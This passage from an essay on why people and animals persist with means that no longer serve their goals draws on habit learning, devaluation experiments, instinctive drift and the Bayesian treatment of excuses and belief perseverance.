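The runner should check when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*. Suppose she loses 1 unit of whatever she cares about by checking (*c*), and 20 units by running for a week on a harmful target (*L*). While her knee is healthy, the chance that twenty miles a week is bad for her (*p*) might be one in a hundred. Checking would then save her 0.2 units on average, which is less than the 1 unit she would lose, so she should run without checking. When the knee swells, the chance might rise to nine in ten, and checking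 would save her 18 units on average. With these numbers, she should check whenever the chance is greater than one in twenty.

The policy becomes irrational when a person still holds her primary goal, has evidence that the secondary goal has probably stopped serving it, and carries on without checking, even though checking would take little effort compared with the likely harm. She need not have weighed the effort against the harm. But she must be able to notice the evidence, and her policy can make that harder, because someone who has trained herself to think only about miles may treat a swollen knee as just another obstacle to running them.

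The runner can protect herself by deciding in advance what will make her stop and think. Exceptions to a rule of honesty are risky because almost any awkward truth can seem to justify one. A swollen knee is easier to recognize, and her physiotherapist has already told her to rest whenever she sees it. A target of twenty miles a week except when the knee swells would give her nearly all the benefits of the old target. If she had run sixteen miles by Sunday and her knee was swollen, she would not need to work out how many were left.

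## Learned value that outlasts its purpose

Mill thought people come to want a means because they associate it with pleasure, but he did not say how much each experience strengthens the association or how quickly it fades when the means stops working. Psychologists later studied both questions in animals, and one answer is a simple rule for updating the value of an act. An animal that learns by this rule can go on working for food it would refuse to eat, so it can pursue a useless means without a false belief about the end.

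### Stored value and planning

Let V be the value that an animal attaches to an act, such as pressing a lever. After each press it gets a reward r, which may be zero, and V changes as follows:

V ← V + α(r − V)

The new value, on the right of the arrow, replaces the old one. The difference r − V is how much better or worse the result was than the animal expected. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, determines how far a single result moves the value. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a well-known rule of this kind in 1972.

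Suppose pressing has a stored value of 10, because it has always brought food worth 10, and the food then becomes worthless. If α is 0.2, the first worthless pellet changes the stored value by 0.2 × (0 − 10) = −2, so it falls to 8. The next pellet removes a fifth of the remaining value.

| Worthless pellets so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored value of pressing | 10 | 8 | 6.4 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 3.3 |
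| Planner's value of pressing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An animal that could do something else worth 3 would press the lever six times before it switched.

A planner instead stores what each act leads to. When it has to choose, it works out the value of an act by multiplying the probability of each outcome by what that outcome is worth now. Once it knows that the pellets are worthless, it gives pressing a value of 0 without having to press again.

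The difference is even larger if the animal learns about the food somewhere else. The rule changes the value of pressing only after a press, so if a rat discovers in its home cage that the pellets make it sick, its stored value for pressing the lever stays at 10.

Stored values are useful because planning is hard. An animal with three options at each of ten steps would have to compare 59,049 sequences to plan, but with stored values it compares only three numbers at each step. *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will* (Dayan, Niv and colleagues, 2006) describes a theory in which the brain uses both methods, and the more reliable one controls behavior. Planning is more reliable early on because it makes better use of a few experiences. After long practice, the stored values are accurate, while long calculations still introduce errors, so the stored values take control.

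Value can also spread from an end to a means. If a light has often come on just before food, the light itself works as a reward, and an animal will learn to press a lever that turns it on even if no food follows. Mill's miser may have learned to value coins in a similar way, although pleasure is not part of the rule.

### Rats and spoiled pellets

To test whether an animal is planning when it presses a lever for food, an experimenter can make the food unappealing to it without letting it get that food from the lever again. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, did this with hungry rats. The rats pressed a lever for one food and received another for free. Away from the lever, the experimenters then made some rats ill after they ate the food they had worked for, and others ill after they ate the free food. Finally, they returned the rats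 to the lever, which no longer delivered anything.

If the lever had still delivered pellets, the rats could have learned to press less after tasting one. Without pellets, a rat that relied on stored value should at first have pressed as much as before, because it had never become ill after pressing the lever. But the rats that had come to dislike the food they worked for pressed less than the others. They seem to have known which food the lever produced and used this knowledge to decide whether to press.

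In 1982, Adams found that more training changed the result. Illness reduced pressing in rats that had earned 100 pellets but had little effect on pressing in rats that had earned 500. Rats trained this long refuse the pellets if someone offers them, so they are not wrong about the food. Psychologists call an act goal-directed if it changes when its outcome loses value, and a habit if it does not. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* notes that extra training does not always have this effect, even in rats.

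Dickinson argued in 1985 that long training turns a rat's pressing into a habit because the rat stops experiencing how its pressing affects its food. At first, the rat presses in bursts and its pellets come in bursts too, so it can see that pressing less means eating less. After long training, it presses at a steady rate and no longer sees what happens when it slows down. If this is right, a rat should also form a habit after little training if its pellets depend only loosely on how fast it presses, and Dickinson reports that this happens. Someone who has run exactly twenty miles a week for a year is in a similar position, because she has no recent ten-mile week to compare with her usual one.

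Even a planner can use an out-of-date value. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues trained hungry rats to press a lever for pellets, then tested them when they were less hungry, again with a lever that delivered nothing. The rats pressed just as much, unless they had eaten the pellets before when they were not hungry. A rat may have to learn from experience that pellets are worth less when it is not hungry. Until then, it may plan correctly how to get pellets but value them as it did when it was hungry. This may also explain some of Allport's evidence for motives that outlive their origin, such as rats that performed a learned task when full.

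This kind of error resembles goal displacement more than a lever-pressing habit does. The woman who has run sixteen miles by Sunday is planning, because she works out how many miles are left and when she can run them. But the value she attaches to reaching twenty may date from before her injury.

### Coins, capsules and a lit key

Keller and Marian Breland used food rewards to train animals for exhibits and television commercials. By 1961 they had trained more than 6,000 animals from 38 species. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes some of their failures. They easily taught a raccoon to pick up a coin for food, then required it to drop the coin into a metal box. The raccoon rubbed the coin against the inside of the box, pulled it out again and held it for several seconds before letting go. When the Brelands required two coins, the raccoon spent minutes rubbing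 them together and dipping them into the box. The rubbing got worse even though it earned no food, and the Brelands gave up their plan to exhibit a raccoon with a piggy bank.

The Brelands had the same trouble with pigs. A pig had to carry large wooden coins to a bank, usually four or five for each reward. At first it ran back and forth eagerly. Over weeks or months it began to drop the coins on the way, root them along with its snout and toss them in the air, until it needed about ten minutes to move four coins six feet. By then it was not earning enough food for the day. The Brelands suspected that the pigs were not hungry enough, but making them hungrier made the rooting worse.

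In another exhibit, chickens had to peck a plastic capsule off the end of a slide so that it rolled out to a spectator. About a fifth of them failed for a similar reason. After a few successes, they started dragging the capsules into the cage and pounding them on the floor.

The Brelands called this "instinctive drift", because the animals drifted from what they had learned towards the way their species gets food. Raccoons rub and wash their prey, which can remove a crayfish's shell. Pigs root, and chickens hammer seed pods and insects.

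Stored value for the act does not explain why the raccoon rubbed the coins. It had earned food by letting go of coins, never by rubbing them, and rubbing delayed its next meal. If it had acted only from habit, it should have dropped the coins faster and faster. The Brelands were describing their own work as trainers, without comparison groups, and they chose these cases because the training had failed. Still, they saw the rooting in one pig after another.

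Pigeons behaved similarly in a better-controlled experiment. In 1968, Paul Brown and Herbert Jenkins lit a key just before giving pigeons grain, regardless of what the pigeons did. According to *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis*, 68 of the 70 birds pecked the key during 160 trials, and most first pecked it between the 20th and 40th trials. However, grain did follow these pecks, so the birds might have accidentally learned to peck for grain.

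David and Harriet Williams ruled this out in 1969 by withholding the grain whenever a bird pecked the lit key, so a pigeon only had to leave the key alone to be fed. *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons* reports that only one bird in their first experiment collected more than 90 percent of the available grain. The others kept pecking, though less than they would have if pecking had not lost them grain. In a simulation that reproduces the birds' general behavior, pigeons lose almost half of the fifty rewards available in each session.

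Pigeons may have learned to peck at signs of food by pecking at food all their lives. Woodruff and Starr (1978), in *Autoshaping of initial feeding and drinking reactions in newly hatched chicks*, tested this explanation by force-feeding chicks from hatching, so that they never approached or pecked at food. The chicks still approached a lit key that signaled food or water and made feeding or drinking movements at it. They did not do so when the key signaled sand or lit up at times unrelated to food. This is strong evidence that the response is inborn, although the chick has to learn which signs to direct it at.

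### A food cup that runs away

Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, put hungry young chicks, one at a time, in a straight runway with a food cup that moved in the same direction as the chick. For twenty of the forty chicks, the cup moved twice as far as the chick, so it got farther away when the chick approached and caught up when the chick walked away. A chick that started 7.6 centimeters from the cup could reach it by walking 7.6 centimeters in the opposite direction. For the other twenty, the cup moved half as far as the chick, so they could reach it by approaching but had to walk farther than usual.

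Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with one minute per trial to reach the cup. For half of each group only the cup moved, and for the other half everything the chick could see moved with it.

| What moved | Cup moved half as far as the chick | Cup moved twice as far as the chick |
|---|---|---|
| The cup alone | 99% of trials successful | 35% |
| Everything in view | 94% | 22% |

When Hershberger switched off the machinery at the end, all four groups succeeded on at least 96 percent of trials, so the chicks clearly could walk to food and wanted it.

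They may simply have failed to learn how the runway worked. But the chicks in the group where only the cup moved improved at first and then got worse. They learned to go to a piece of glitter tape that marked where the cup would meet them. Then they began to turn towards the cup too early, which drove it away. Hershberger thinks they were torn between the tape and the cup. He uses the experiment to support a theory that animals choose what they want to see rather than particular muscle movements, which follow automatically. On this theory, a chick that wants the cup to look larger will run at it even when this makes it look smaller.

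One chick found a way around the problem. It faced the side wall with its head up, apparently watching the tape above the cup, and sidestepped until the tape was directly in front of it. Then it lowered its head and ate. It succeeded on 54 of its last 60 trials, but whenever it lowered its head too soon and saw the cup, it chased the cup away as the other chicks did.

### Habit or an inborn response

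The overtrained rat and the pigeon both do something that no longer gets them anything they want. The rat presses because it has stored a value for pressing itself, while the pigeon has stored a value for the light and pecks at it because pigeons peck at things that predict food.

| | Planning | Habit | Inborn response to a sign of reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| What drives the act | What the act would lead to now | The stored value of the act | The stored value of the sign |
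| What the animal does | Whatever it works out will succeed | Whatever brought reward before | What its species does around food |
| If the food becomes unpleasant | It stops once it knows | It continues until the act has disappointed it often enough | Researchers disagree about whether it needs to learn this afresh |
| If the act cancels the food | It stops once it knows | The act gradually loses its value | It can continue for as long as the sign predicts food |

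Dayan and colleagues modeled the pigeon's case mathematically. The bird learns three quantities with the update rule: V, the food it gets on average when the light comes on; Q(wait), the food it gets when it leaves the key alone; and Q(peck), the food it gets when it pecks. With enough experience, it correctly learns that waiting is worth 1 and pecking is worth 0. If nothing else affected its choice, it would almost always wait.

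The model then adds an inborn pull towards pecking that grows with V. A weight *w*, between 0 and 1, sets how much this pull counts against what the bird has learned about its actions:

preference for waiting = (1 − *w*) × (Q(wait) − Q(peck)) − *w* × V

In the simulations, birds with a weight of 0.2 end up waiting on nearly every trial, and birds with a weight of 0.8 on only about 40 percent. With a weight of two thirds, they wait half the time. We can check this result by hand. A bird that waits half the time gets food half the time, so V is ½. The pull towards pecking is ⅔ × ½ = ⅓, and the learned advantage of waiting is ⅓ × 1 = ⅓. They cancel out, so the bird is as likely to peck as to wait.

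The equation also shows why more practice may not help. The more often the bird waits, the more food it gets when the light is on. This raises V, which strengthens the pull towards pecking. The bird keeps making the mistake even though all the values it has learned are accurate.

This model does not explain why the Brelands' animals performed well before they drifted. Dayan and colleagues suggest that the animals were planning at first, and so could foresee that rooting would delay the food. Once habit takes over, the animal no longer looks ahead, and the inborn pull has only a stored value to overcome. They propose testing this with brain lesions that shift rats between planning and habit. If they are right, habit contributes to instinctive drift even though it does not determine what the animal drifts towards.

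Dayan and colleagues expect similar errors outside the laboratory. Wolfgang Köhler found that a dog would run around a fence to reach food when released far from the food, but would run straight at the fence when released close by. A person on her way to work might stop at a bakery, or choose a longer route that passes one, because the sight of a cream bun pulls her towards it. In their model, she doesn't need two sets of goals to act this way, because the inborn response and the learned one can aim at the same food. The inborn response offers few ways of getting it, mostly approaching and eating. The pigeon's error is therefore closer to a mistaken means than to a displaced goal, since the pigeon seems to want grain throughout.

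### The dispute over human habits

Habit can lead people to do things they know are pointless. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) repeat an example of a professor who tries to enter his building through a door he has used for years, although he knows it is closed for renovation. When he notices his mistake, he walks to another door. It is less clear whether practice alone can make people keep working for something they no longer want, as it does with rats.

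In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and two colleagues reported that longer training can lead people to keep working for a reward they no longer want. They trained 31 people for either one or three days to press keys for M&Ms or corn chips. The participants then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Those with one day of training pressed less for that snack afterwards, while those with three days kept pressing.

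de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, tried to produce such habits in five experiments and failed each time. In the first, participants pressed a pedal to avoid a mild electric shock to one wrist or the other. The experimenters then disconnected one of the electrodes, so there was no longer any reason to press that pedal. In the second, the threat was an unpleasant noise in one ear. In the third, people earned coins, some of which later cost them points. The last two experiments repeated Tricomi's procedure as closely as possible in New York and Amsterdam.

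| Task | People | Less and more training | Evidence on whether more training strengthens habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding shocks | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal | 1.8 to 1 against |
| Avoiding noise | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | 1.4 to 1 in favor |
| Earning coins | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per signal | 4.0 to 1 against |
| Earning snacks, New York | 64 | About 1,900 or 8,600 presses | 4.0 to 1 against |
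| Earning snacks, Amsterdam | 51 | About 2,100 or 11,400 presses | 3.7 to 1 against |

The last column gives Bayes factors, which compare how well the results fit two statistical models, one in which training changes people's sensitivity to the lost value and one in which it does not. Ratios below about 3 to 1 are weak evidence. Even the hint of an effect in the noise experiment is unconvincing, because people with 96 trials behaved no more habitually than people with 4.

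In the shock experiment, people cut their responses by 74 percent on the side that was now safe and by only 2 percent on the other, so they were clearly considering what their actions would achieve. In the snack experiments, participants kept pressing for the food they had just eaten too much of, but no more after three days than after one.

There are several possible reasons why extra training made no difference. Rats take longer to form habits when they can choose between two responses, and three of the five experiments gave people a choice. Tricomi's participants lay in a noisy brain scanner, which may have made it harder to think. A few days of training may also be too short. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* points out that everyday habits take weeks or months to form, whereas laboratory training packs many repetitions into a few sessions.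 It also reports inducing habits with a new task.

Later researchers tested the scanner explanation and repeated the snack task with more people. Eva Pool and colleagues ran the task in four laboratories and found no effect of training length. Rani Gera and colleagues put their participants in a scanner and got almost the same result. But both teams noticed that many people kept pressing for the unwanted snack after only one day of training. They proposed that the task creates habits so quickly that further training has little effect.

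*The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler explanation, that these people still wanted the snack. They knew they wouldn't have to eat it on the spot, and they might have liked some for later. Others may have pressed because they were bored. To avoid this, the researchers used money instead of food and told participants that one of the two rewards would now cost them money. Of 107 people, 71 clearly changed their behavior, and most of the other 36 changed it at least a little. Three days of training again made no detectable difference. The people who kept pressing tended to be those who had misunderstood the change, since they did not rate the costly reward as less pleasant. The researchers also reanalyzed the two earlier teams' data and found that people had pressed more when eating the snack had put them off it less.

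This is a serious problem for using persistence as evidence of habit. A participant who keeps pressing because she wants chips for the journey home is planning sensibly. *Kicking the habit* (2018) raises a related doubt about an earlier task, because people who seemed to be acting from habit knew about outcomes that could have guided their choices. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) studied a different test, in which responding prevents a reward, much as pecking did for the pigeons. It did not detect habits after extended training either.

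Researchers have had more success when they made it harder for people to think. In *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits*, people with more practice were more likely to give the old response when they answered within about half a second to a second, but this effect largely disappeared when they had two and a half to three seconds. In *Taxing working memory shifts the balance from goals to stimulus-response habits* (van Timmeren, Watson and colleagues, 2022), half of the participants had to keep something else in mind during the test. These participants responded more often to signals for rewards that had lost their value.

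People probably store values for their actions but can usually override them if they have a few seconds and nothing else to think about. This fits the professor at the closed door. It doesn't explain why a runner would spend a whole afternoon planning four more miles, unless the stored value is attached to the target rather than to the act of running, which none of these experiments tested.

### Irrational or built for another environment

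The Brelands concluded that nobody can understand an animal's behavior without knowing its instincts, evolutionary history and normal environment. The biologist Niko Tinbergen's work on digger wasps, which Timberlake (2001) uses as an illustration, shows why. When a wasp leaves its burrow to hunt, it memorizes where the entrance is relative to nearby landmarks. If someone moves the landmarks while it is away, it looks for its burrow in the wrong place. There seems to be nothing wrong with the wasp, since landmarks do not usually move.

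The pigeon's case is similar. Dayan and colleagues suppose that evolution has given inborn responses a high weight because they usually work. Outside a laboratory, a bird that pecks at signs of grain will generally find grain and never meet a light that takes the grain away. Habits are also useful in stable surroundings, where what worked yesterday will probably work today. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues add that forming strong habits after very little experience would harm an animal, because it would be stuck with them in places that were still changing.

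This explains why animals have these dispositions, but it does not show that their actions serve them well now. The pig was hungry and did not earn enough to eat, so it was doing badly by its own standard, as far as we can tell what that standard is.

Whether the pig was also irrational depends on whether it could have done better. Raz treats irrationality as a failure of abilities such as re-examining one's conclusions, and it would be odd to criticize an animal for not using an ability it never had. The one pigeon that collected nearly all its grain suggests that some pigeons can learn to wait. But that pigeon may have been less drawn to the light, rather than better at resisting it.

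The overtrained rat seems a better candidate. Rats with less training stop pressing for food that makes them ill, so rats can combine what they know about the lever with what they know about the food. If the overtrained rat still knows both things and presses anyway, it is failing to use an ability it has. But some psychologists who follow Dickinson think that after long, steady training a rat no longer keeps track of the connection between pressing and pellets. In that case its error is closer to ignorance. We cannot tell which is true from a test at an empty lever, because the rat would press in either case.

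It is harder to excuse people in this way when they have time to think. Nobody expects the professor to have planned his route while he was thinking about his research, but the runner has all of Sunday to ask herself what the miles are for. If she does, and lowers her target, twenty miles may still appeal to her for a while. She should expect this if the update rule describes her at all, because a stored value falls only with new experience. She need not conclude that she secretly prefers mileage to health. In the meantime, she could put her log in a drawer, since the chick did best when it kept its eyes off the cup.

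## Why failing means survive the evidence

The stored value of an act falls a little each time the act disappoints, so a habit that no longer brings rewards usually fades. A mistaken belief about means can last much longer. The woman who thinks that running heals her knee has felt it get worse after every run, but each time she has blamed something else. Other people keep to a bad method because they avoid the experiences that would teach them a better one, and some see that a project is failing but put more money into it anyway. These errors call for different remedies, and each kind of persistence is right in some circumstances.

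### One failure and two suspects

When the runner's knee hurts on Tuesday, the pain counts against her cure only if the conditions for the cure were right. Perhaps it was too cold, or her shoes were worn out. Her belief that the conditions were right is an auxiliary assumption, a background belief she can reject when a prediction fails in order to keep her main belief. The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that a failed experiment shows that at least one of a group of hypotheses is wrong, but not which one.

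We can use probability theory to work out how much a failure should count against the cure and how much against the conditions. Suppose the runner is 90 percent sure that running heals her knee, and thinks Tuesday's conditions were as likely to be right as wrong. Her knee will feel better on Wednesday if running heals it and the conditions were right, and will hurt otherwise.

| | Before the run | After the knee hurts |
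|---|---|---|
| Running heals, conditions right | 0.45 | 0 |
| Running heals, conditions wrong | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| Running does not heal, conditions right | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Running does not heal, conditions wrong | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The pain rules out the first row. The other rows add up to 0.55, so she divides each of them by 0.55 to make the total 1 again. Her belief in the cure falls only from 0.9 to about 0.82, while her belief that the conditions were right falls from 0.5 to about 0.09. Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, uses a general formula from the philosopher Michael Strevens. If *h* is the main belief, *a* is the auxiliary assumption, and the two are independent, then

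P(*h* after a failure) = P(*h*) × (1 − P(*a*)) / (1 − P(*a*) × P(*h*))

The runner has made no mistake in her reasoning so far. She blames the weather because she was much less sure of it than of the cure, and she would do so even if she had no wish to be right. If she had been 90 percent sure of both, the same pain would have lowered her belief in the cure to 47 percent.

### The price of a fresh excuse

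On Thursday the weather is mild and the knee hurts again, so she blames her shoes. Suppose each run depends on a new condition, independent of the others, that is as likely to be right as wrong. Her odds in favor of the cure start at 9 to 1, and each painful run halves them.

| Painful runs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that running heals | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
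| Chance that the next run helps | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.11 |

So she can reasonably make excuses, but each one should lower her confidence. If she is still 90 percent sure after five excuses, she has gone wrong.

The lower row matters more when she decides what to do. If a day's rest had a three in ten chance of making the knee feel better, she should rest after the third painful run, even though she would still think it slightly more likely than not that running heals. Her excuses protect her belief by making the cure less useful, because even a genuine treatment will often fail if it works only when several things go right.

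One excuse that covers every failure requires fewer assumptions than a new excuse each time. If she says that running heals knees but not in winter, she relies on a single assumption, and her belief stays at 0.82 however many times her knee hurts before spring. But she is then committed to predicting that running will work in warm weather. On the assumptions of this example, one painful run in warm weather would refute the cure completely. If she blames the heat in May, she needs a second assumption.

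In real life, knees often get better by themselves, so the runner may have an occasional good day and credit it to the cure. This will make her even slower to notice that the cure doesn't work.

Astronomers also had to decide what to blame when a prediction failed. In the early nineteenth century, Uranus did not move as Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams kept the theory and assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and in 1846 observers found Neptune. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, Le Verrier proposed another planet, Vulcan. Several astronomers thought they had seen it, but it does not exist. Einstein's general relativity later explained Mercury's orbit without it.

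Le Verrier's reasoning was sensible and much the same both times, but people got different results when they looked. The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought scientists could reasonably protect the core of a theory as long as changing the surrounding assumptions led to new predictions, some of which came true. The runner's excuses have not led to any such predictions. She could predict that her knee will feel better once she buys new shoes, but by the time she buys them she has stopped talking about shoes.

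Gershman argues that resistance to evidence can be rational if the person had good grounds for her main belief and if her excuses were reasonably likely and would have produced the failure. He thinks people's everyday theories often suit this reasoning, because people expect events to have few causes and those causes to work reliably. He does not claim that people actually follow the formula, and nobody has yet measured all the beliefs needed to test it properly.

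Some evidence suggests that people adjust their excuses to the facts. Dorfman, Gershman and colleagues had players choose between two mines in search of gold. Some players knew that a bandit sometimes replaced whatever was in the mine with rocks, and others knew that a tycoon sometimes replaced it with gold. Players learned more from finding rocks in the tycoon condition, where the rocks could only have come from the mine. This is what the theory predicts. But players also learned too much from good news overall, which suggests that hope plays some part.

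Gershman recommends correcting someone who explains evidence away by challenging the excuses rather than the main belief. In the 1920s, Hans Pettersson's assistants reported flashes of light that Ernest Rutherford's laboratory could not find. James Chadwick settled the dispute by showing that the assistants reported just as many flashes when no particles could have caused any. The runner's physiotherapist could likewise ask her to name all the conditions for a fair trial, then make sure they are met. If the runner is 95 percent sure beforehand that the conditions are right, one painful run should lower her belief in the cure from 0.9 to 0.31, which is further than four painful runs with excuses would lower it.

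### The poison oracle

The best-known description of people explaining failures away is in the anthropologist Edward Evans-Pritchard's *Witchcraft, Oracles and Magic among the Azande* (1937). The Azande of central Africa consulted a poison oracle before a marriage or a long journey, or to find out who was bewitching them. An operator fed poison to a chicken and asked the oracle to kill it if, for example, a certain man had committed adultery. He then usually fed poison to a second chicken and asked the oracle to spare it if the man was guilty. The verdict was valid only if one bird died and the other lived.

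If the poison kills a chicken with some fixed probability *p*, whatever the question, the two tests agree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than one half. The Azande must therefore have been used to contradictions, and they had many explanations for them. Someone might have gathered the wrong kind of poison or kept it too long, the operator might have broken a taboo, or a witch might have interfered.

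The runner thinks of her excuses as she needs them, but the Azande already believed in witches and taboos for other reasons they thought were good. They blamed witchcraft for sickness and poor harvests, so they could easily suppose that a witch had interfered with a chicken. In terms of the formula, they gave a low probability to the assumption that nothing had gone wrong, so a failed test only slightly lowered their confidence in the oracle. Evans-Pritchard found that they reasoned intelligently within these beliefs. For example, they would test a new batch of poison and reject it if it killed every bird, but they had no position outside the beliefs from which to question them.

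It is hard to call any one Zande irrational for trusting the oracle. A man who doubted it would also have had to doubt most of what his neighbors believed about illness and death, with no better theory to replace it. The oracle also served some purposes well enough. Evans-Pritchard used it to run his own household and said he found it as satisfactory as any other method he knew. Almost any procedure will do for deciding whether to travel this week or next, as long as everyone accepts the result, but using the oracle to identify adulterers meant condemning people by chance.

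A fair test would have been to have everyone agree that the poison was good, then ask the oracle about facts that someone present already knew. But many of its verdicts could never have been proved wrong. If it warned a man that a journey would kill him, he stayed at home, and nobody found out whether he would have died.

### Beliefs that outlive their evidence

In all these cases the believer explains why something went wrong. People can also keep a belief after accepting that their evidence for it was worthless. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, showed this in two experiments with 60 high-school girls and 144 undergraduate women. Participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and were given false scores, some of 24 out of 25 and others of only 10. The experimenters then explained that they had assigned the scores at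 random. Participants understood this, but those given high scores still rated themselves as better at the task than those given low scores did. In the second experiment, people who had only watched also kept their false impressions of the participants' ability.

One likely explanation is that people look for reasons for what they are told. A woman who hears that she is good at recognizing real notes may remember that her friends confide in her. That memory is true, and she still has it after the experimenter admits the feedback was made up. In 1980, Craig Anderson, Lepper and Ross had people read about two firefighters whose records suggested either that risk-takers do the job well or that they do it badly. Participants mostly kept their theory even after the experimenters told them that both firefighters were fictitious. They held on to it more firmly if they had written an explanation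 of why it might be true.

So the woman with the high score may not be ignoring the retraction. Her mistake is that she searched her memory only for events that fit a high score. If the experimenters had given her a low score, she would probably have remembered the friend whose misery she failed to notice, and that memory would have been just as true.

If this is right, telling her that the score was false will not be enough, because she also has to discount the reasons it led her to find. Ross and colleagues tried explaining to participants how false impressions can outlast their evidence, and this generally removed participants' mistaken beliefs about themselves. In 2007, Cathy McFarland and colleagues noticed a simpler problem. The original experimenters had told people that their scores were false, but not that the test itself was a sham. A participant might reasonably think she had done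 well on a real test even without an official score. McFarland's team found that telling participants the test was bogus too worked about as well as the longer explanation.

Later studies of corrected news stories and similar misinformation suggest that the remaining effect is usually small. In 2020, Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky pooled 32 studies with about 6,500 people. People who read false information and then a correction still differed from people who never read the false information, but the correlation was only about 0.05. Corrections worked less well when people had heard the false claim repeatedly, or when the correction came late. The runner has repeated her claim to herself for months, so she is probably harder to correct than a student who held a false belief for ten minutes.

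### Delusion and strange experience

Sullivan-Bissett (2025), in *Irrationality*, describes a more extreme case, in which Glen believes that an impostor has replaced his daughter. His very strange experience when he looks at her gives him some basis for this belief. But he keeps it even though the supposed impostor knows things that only his daughter could know and nobody else suspects her. Sullivan-Bissett says that a rational belief needs sufficient evidence and must also remain sensitive to evidence against it. Glen seems to fail the second requirement badly, but it is less clear how badly he fails the first.

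Psychiatrists call this the Capgras delusion. People who have it can recognize a familiar face, but they often lack the bodily response that normally comes with recognition, which researchers can measure as a slight increase in sweating. The psychologist Brendan Maher argued that delusions are normal attempts to explain abnormal experiences. On his view, Glen's reasoning may be normal, which would make Glen more like the woman with the misprinted map than the woman with the cure.

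But some people with damage to the front of the brain also lack this response to familiar faces, yet do not conclude that their families are impostors. Max Coltheart and others therefore think a delusion requires a second fault, in how people evaluate the idea once it occurs to them.

Glen's experience would have to be extremely strong evidence to justify his belief on its own. Suppose he would ordinarily put the odds that his daughter is an impostor at one in a million, and that his experience is a thousand times more likely if she is an impostor than if she is not. He should then put the odds at one in a thousand, and remain almost certain that she is his daughter. For the belief to be reasonable, the experience would have to be more than a million times more likely if she is an impostor. Coltheart and two colleagues argued in 2010 that the evidence might be that strong for someone who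 knows nothing of his brain injury. In their view, Glen would be at fault for disregarding what he learns afterwards. Ryan McKay replied that they had made the idea of an impostor too plausible to begin with, and that the patient already gives too little weight to how unlikely it is.

Whether Glen is irrational also depends on the standard we use. Sullivan-Bissett contrasts the standard of an ideal reasoner with one that allows for human limits. Glen's belief is irrational by the ideal standard, even if it is understandable. Someone who allows for human limits may hesitate to call it irrational, since we all have to trust our sense of who is familiar, and Glen has never had a reason to doubt his.

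Telling Glen what his daughter knows probably does little good, because a well-prepared impostor would know it too. One could instead question whether his feelings are a reliable guide to who she is. One well-known patient thought his parents were impostors when he saw them, but not when they telephoned. A patient who noticed this about himself would have some reason to suspect that the problem lay in his seeing, though that may not be enough to free him from the delusion.

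### The cat and the cold stove

Glen has plenty of evidence against his belief, but many people never get any against theirs. Mark Twain remarked that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, nor on a cold one. Denrell and March (2001) named the hot stove effect after this cat in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. They used it to explain why people and organizations can look averse to risk and change when they are only repeating what worked and avoiding what did not.

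Suppose that a new restaurant is good half the time and poor half the time. A good meal is worth 2 to a diner and a poor one costs her 1, so on average she gains 0.5 by going. She keeps going until her meals there add up to less than zero, and then never goes back. Half of all such diners give up after one meal. Let *q* be the probability that a diner's total ever falls by 1. It falls by 1 at once half the time. The other half of the time it first rises by 2, and then has to fall by 1 three times over. So

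*q* = ½ + ½*q*³

The solution that applies here is about 0.62, so most diners end up avoiding a restaurant they would on average enjoy. Now suppose a good meal is worth 1 and a poor one is worth −2. Every diner who follows the same rule will eventually stop going, and will be right to. A diner who overrates a restaurant goes back and discovers her mistake, but one who underrates it stays away and learns nothing more.

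Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* shows that people can come to underestimate an option just by trying it less often when they think it is worse, even if they don't avoid it completely. Most learners will underestimate it even if they reason perfectly from the evidence they have. Their beliefs fit that evidence, so on Elster's conditions for rational action, they can be criticized only for how much evidence they gathered.

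People seem to be somewhat better at this than the diners in the example. Rich and Gureckis note in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* (2015) that the hot stove effect has been surprisingly hard to produce in the laboratory when people have only one uncertain option to judge. In simple tasks, people often try things just to learn about them.

### Friendly bees

Rich and Gureckis found that people are much more easily trapped when they have to learn a rule. Players in their experiment acted as beekeepers and met cartoon bees that differed in their legs, wings, antennae and body pattern. A player earned a little money by approaching a friendly bee and lost five times as much by approaching a dangerous one. Only bees with a particular pair of features, such as spots and antennae, were dangerous.

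| | No antennae | Antennae |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes | Friendly | Friendly |
| Spots | Friendly, but a trapped player avoids it | Dangerous |

A player who gets stung by a spotted bee may decide to avoid every bee with spots. She never gets stung again, so the rule seems to work perfectly, but she also never discovers that spotted bees without antennae are friendly. Twelve of every sixteen bees are friendly, but she approaches only eight of those twelve.

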